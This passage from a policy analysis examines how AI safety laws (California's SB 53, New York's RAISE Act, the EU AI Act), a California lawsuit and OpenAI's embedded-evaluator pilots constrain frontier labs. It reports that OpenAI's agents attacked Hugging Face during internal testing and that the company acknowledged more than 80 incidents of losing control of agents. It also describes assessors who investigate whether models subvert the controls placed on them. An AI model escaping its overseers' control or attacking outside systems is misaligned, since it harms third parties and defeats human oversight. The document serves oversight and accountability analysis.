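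However, the developer decides how much to promise. In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to comply with SB 53 and the EU code. The Not For Private Gain coalition calls it a watered-down version of the Preparedness Framework, and says it applies largely to models that OpenAI deploys externally and omits the Safety Advisory Group's responsibility for deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold. If so, a release that bypassed the group might breach only the Preparedness Framework, which is voluntary. OpenAI could answer that companies commonly promise more than the law requires, and would promise less if they could be fined for breaking any promise. But staff need to know which of the two documents a court would enforce.

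Under the statute, making a model available to a partner or other third party generally counts as deployment, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. This exception allows outside testing, but it also gives a company a reason to describe a customer trial as an "evaluation", so a reviewer should check what the customers do with the model.

SB 53 forbids retaliation against employees who report a substantial danger of catastrophe or a breach of the law, and it requires large developers to offer an anonymous reporting channel. These protections cover people whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. A salesperson who notices that a contract skipped the committee probably isn't covered, though California's general whistleblower law may protect her if she reports something illegal.

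New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. As amended in 2026, it closely resembles California's law, but it requires developers to report a safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred, while California normally allows 15 days. Faster reporting helps a regulator only if someone has recognised the incident, and OpenAI took about a week to realise that its own models had attacked Hugging Face.

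Neither fine is likely to deter a large company by itself. If a launch would earn $5 million a day and a review would delay it by ten days, skipping the review brings forward $50 million of revenue, which is fifty times California's maximum fine for one violation. Bad publicity and court orders probably matter more.

Illinois has turned to audits. An audit can reveal more about bypasses if it covers access logs and signed contracts as well as the reviews the developer lists. *OpenAI Report Card* notes that OpenAI itself wrote to California's governor after the Hugging Face attack to support adding independent audits to SB 53.

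The EU's code is voluntary, but the AI Act's duties for the most powerful general-purpose models apply whether or not a company signs the code. Signatories assess risks throughout a model's life and send the AI Office a report by the time they place the model on the market. A model that a company uses only for internal processes can remain outside the Act's scope. European regulators could therefore learn late about the kind of internal testing that led to the Hugging Face attack.

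### A lawsuit about internal testing

California had older laws available for that attack, and they don't depend on any definition of deployment. On 16 November 2026 its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued both the PBC and the Foundation under the state's laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight. The state is therefore pursuing the Foundation, which was supposed to oversee safety, as well as the company that ran the tests.

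According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. No court has yet tested these allegations. In CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI said that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, and that the company had made a transparent effort to understand the problem.

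The state is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by both defendants, the total would be $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI, but the court could count violations differently. Bonta is also asking the court to make the defendants surrender any profits from the alleged violations and to order them to stop the practices. An order could impose requirements that no regulator has yet written for internal tests, and disobeying it would be contempt of court.

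### Pledges on auditors and embedded evaluators

In September 2026 six technology companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. They agreed to work with "independent auditors" and to ensure that their AI tools do not hack into systems in unintended ways, according to Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026). OpenAI's Sam Altman had separately promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's systems, after Anthropic made a similar pledge.

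OpenAI announced its first four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months inside the company investigating whether models try to subvert the controls on them, including during internal deployment. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's own alignment tests. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, METR will examine alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Goodfire will analyse models during training.

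OpenAI has considerable control over what these assessors see. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo because of technical infeasibility, security risks or intellectual property, and that it selects the staff Apollo may speak to. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but these terms come from Apollo's own announcement. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said that none of the assessors could read the company's internal Slack messages.

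OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the programme because OpenAI started it voluntarily and the assessors were credible, but concluded that it did not meet Altman's promise. That seems fair, since an employee does not normally need the company's permission to talk to a colleague about work.

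The more important limit for detecting bypasses is what the assessments cover. The published assignments concern how models behave and how well OpenAI tests and monitors them. None includes comparing the company's access logs with the SSC's decisions. Apollo might notice that the SSC had never reviewed a model in internal use, but only if someone gave Apollo the SSC's records.

The rule on conversations could also deter the kind of unprompted tip that alerted Tasha McCauley to the test in India. If an employee who wasn't on the approved list approached Apollo's team, the team would have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An employee who wants to report that management skipped a review will be reluctant to talk if management hears about it first. A company does have legitimate secrets to protect, and OpenAI says it has a process for confirming what assessors learn informally.

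Apollo secured the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, so if OpenAI refuses it a document, readers can at least learn that the assessment was incomplete. A broken pledge has few other certain consequences, because the assessors cannot halt a release and the accord carries no legal penalty. If their agreements with OpenAI allow it, the assessors could pass a serious finding to the SSC, which can halt a release.
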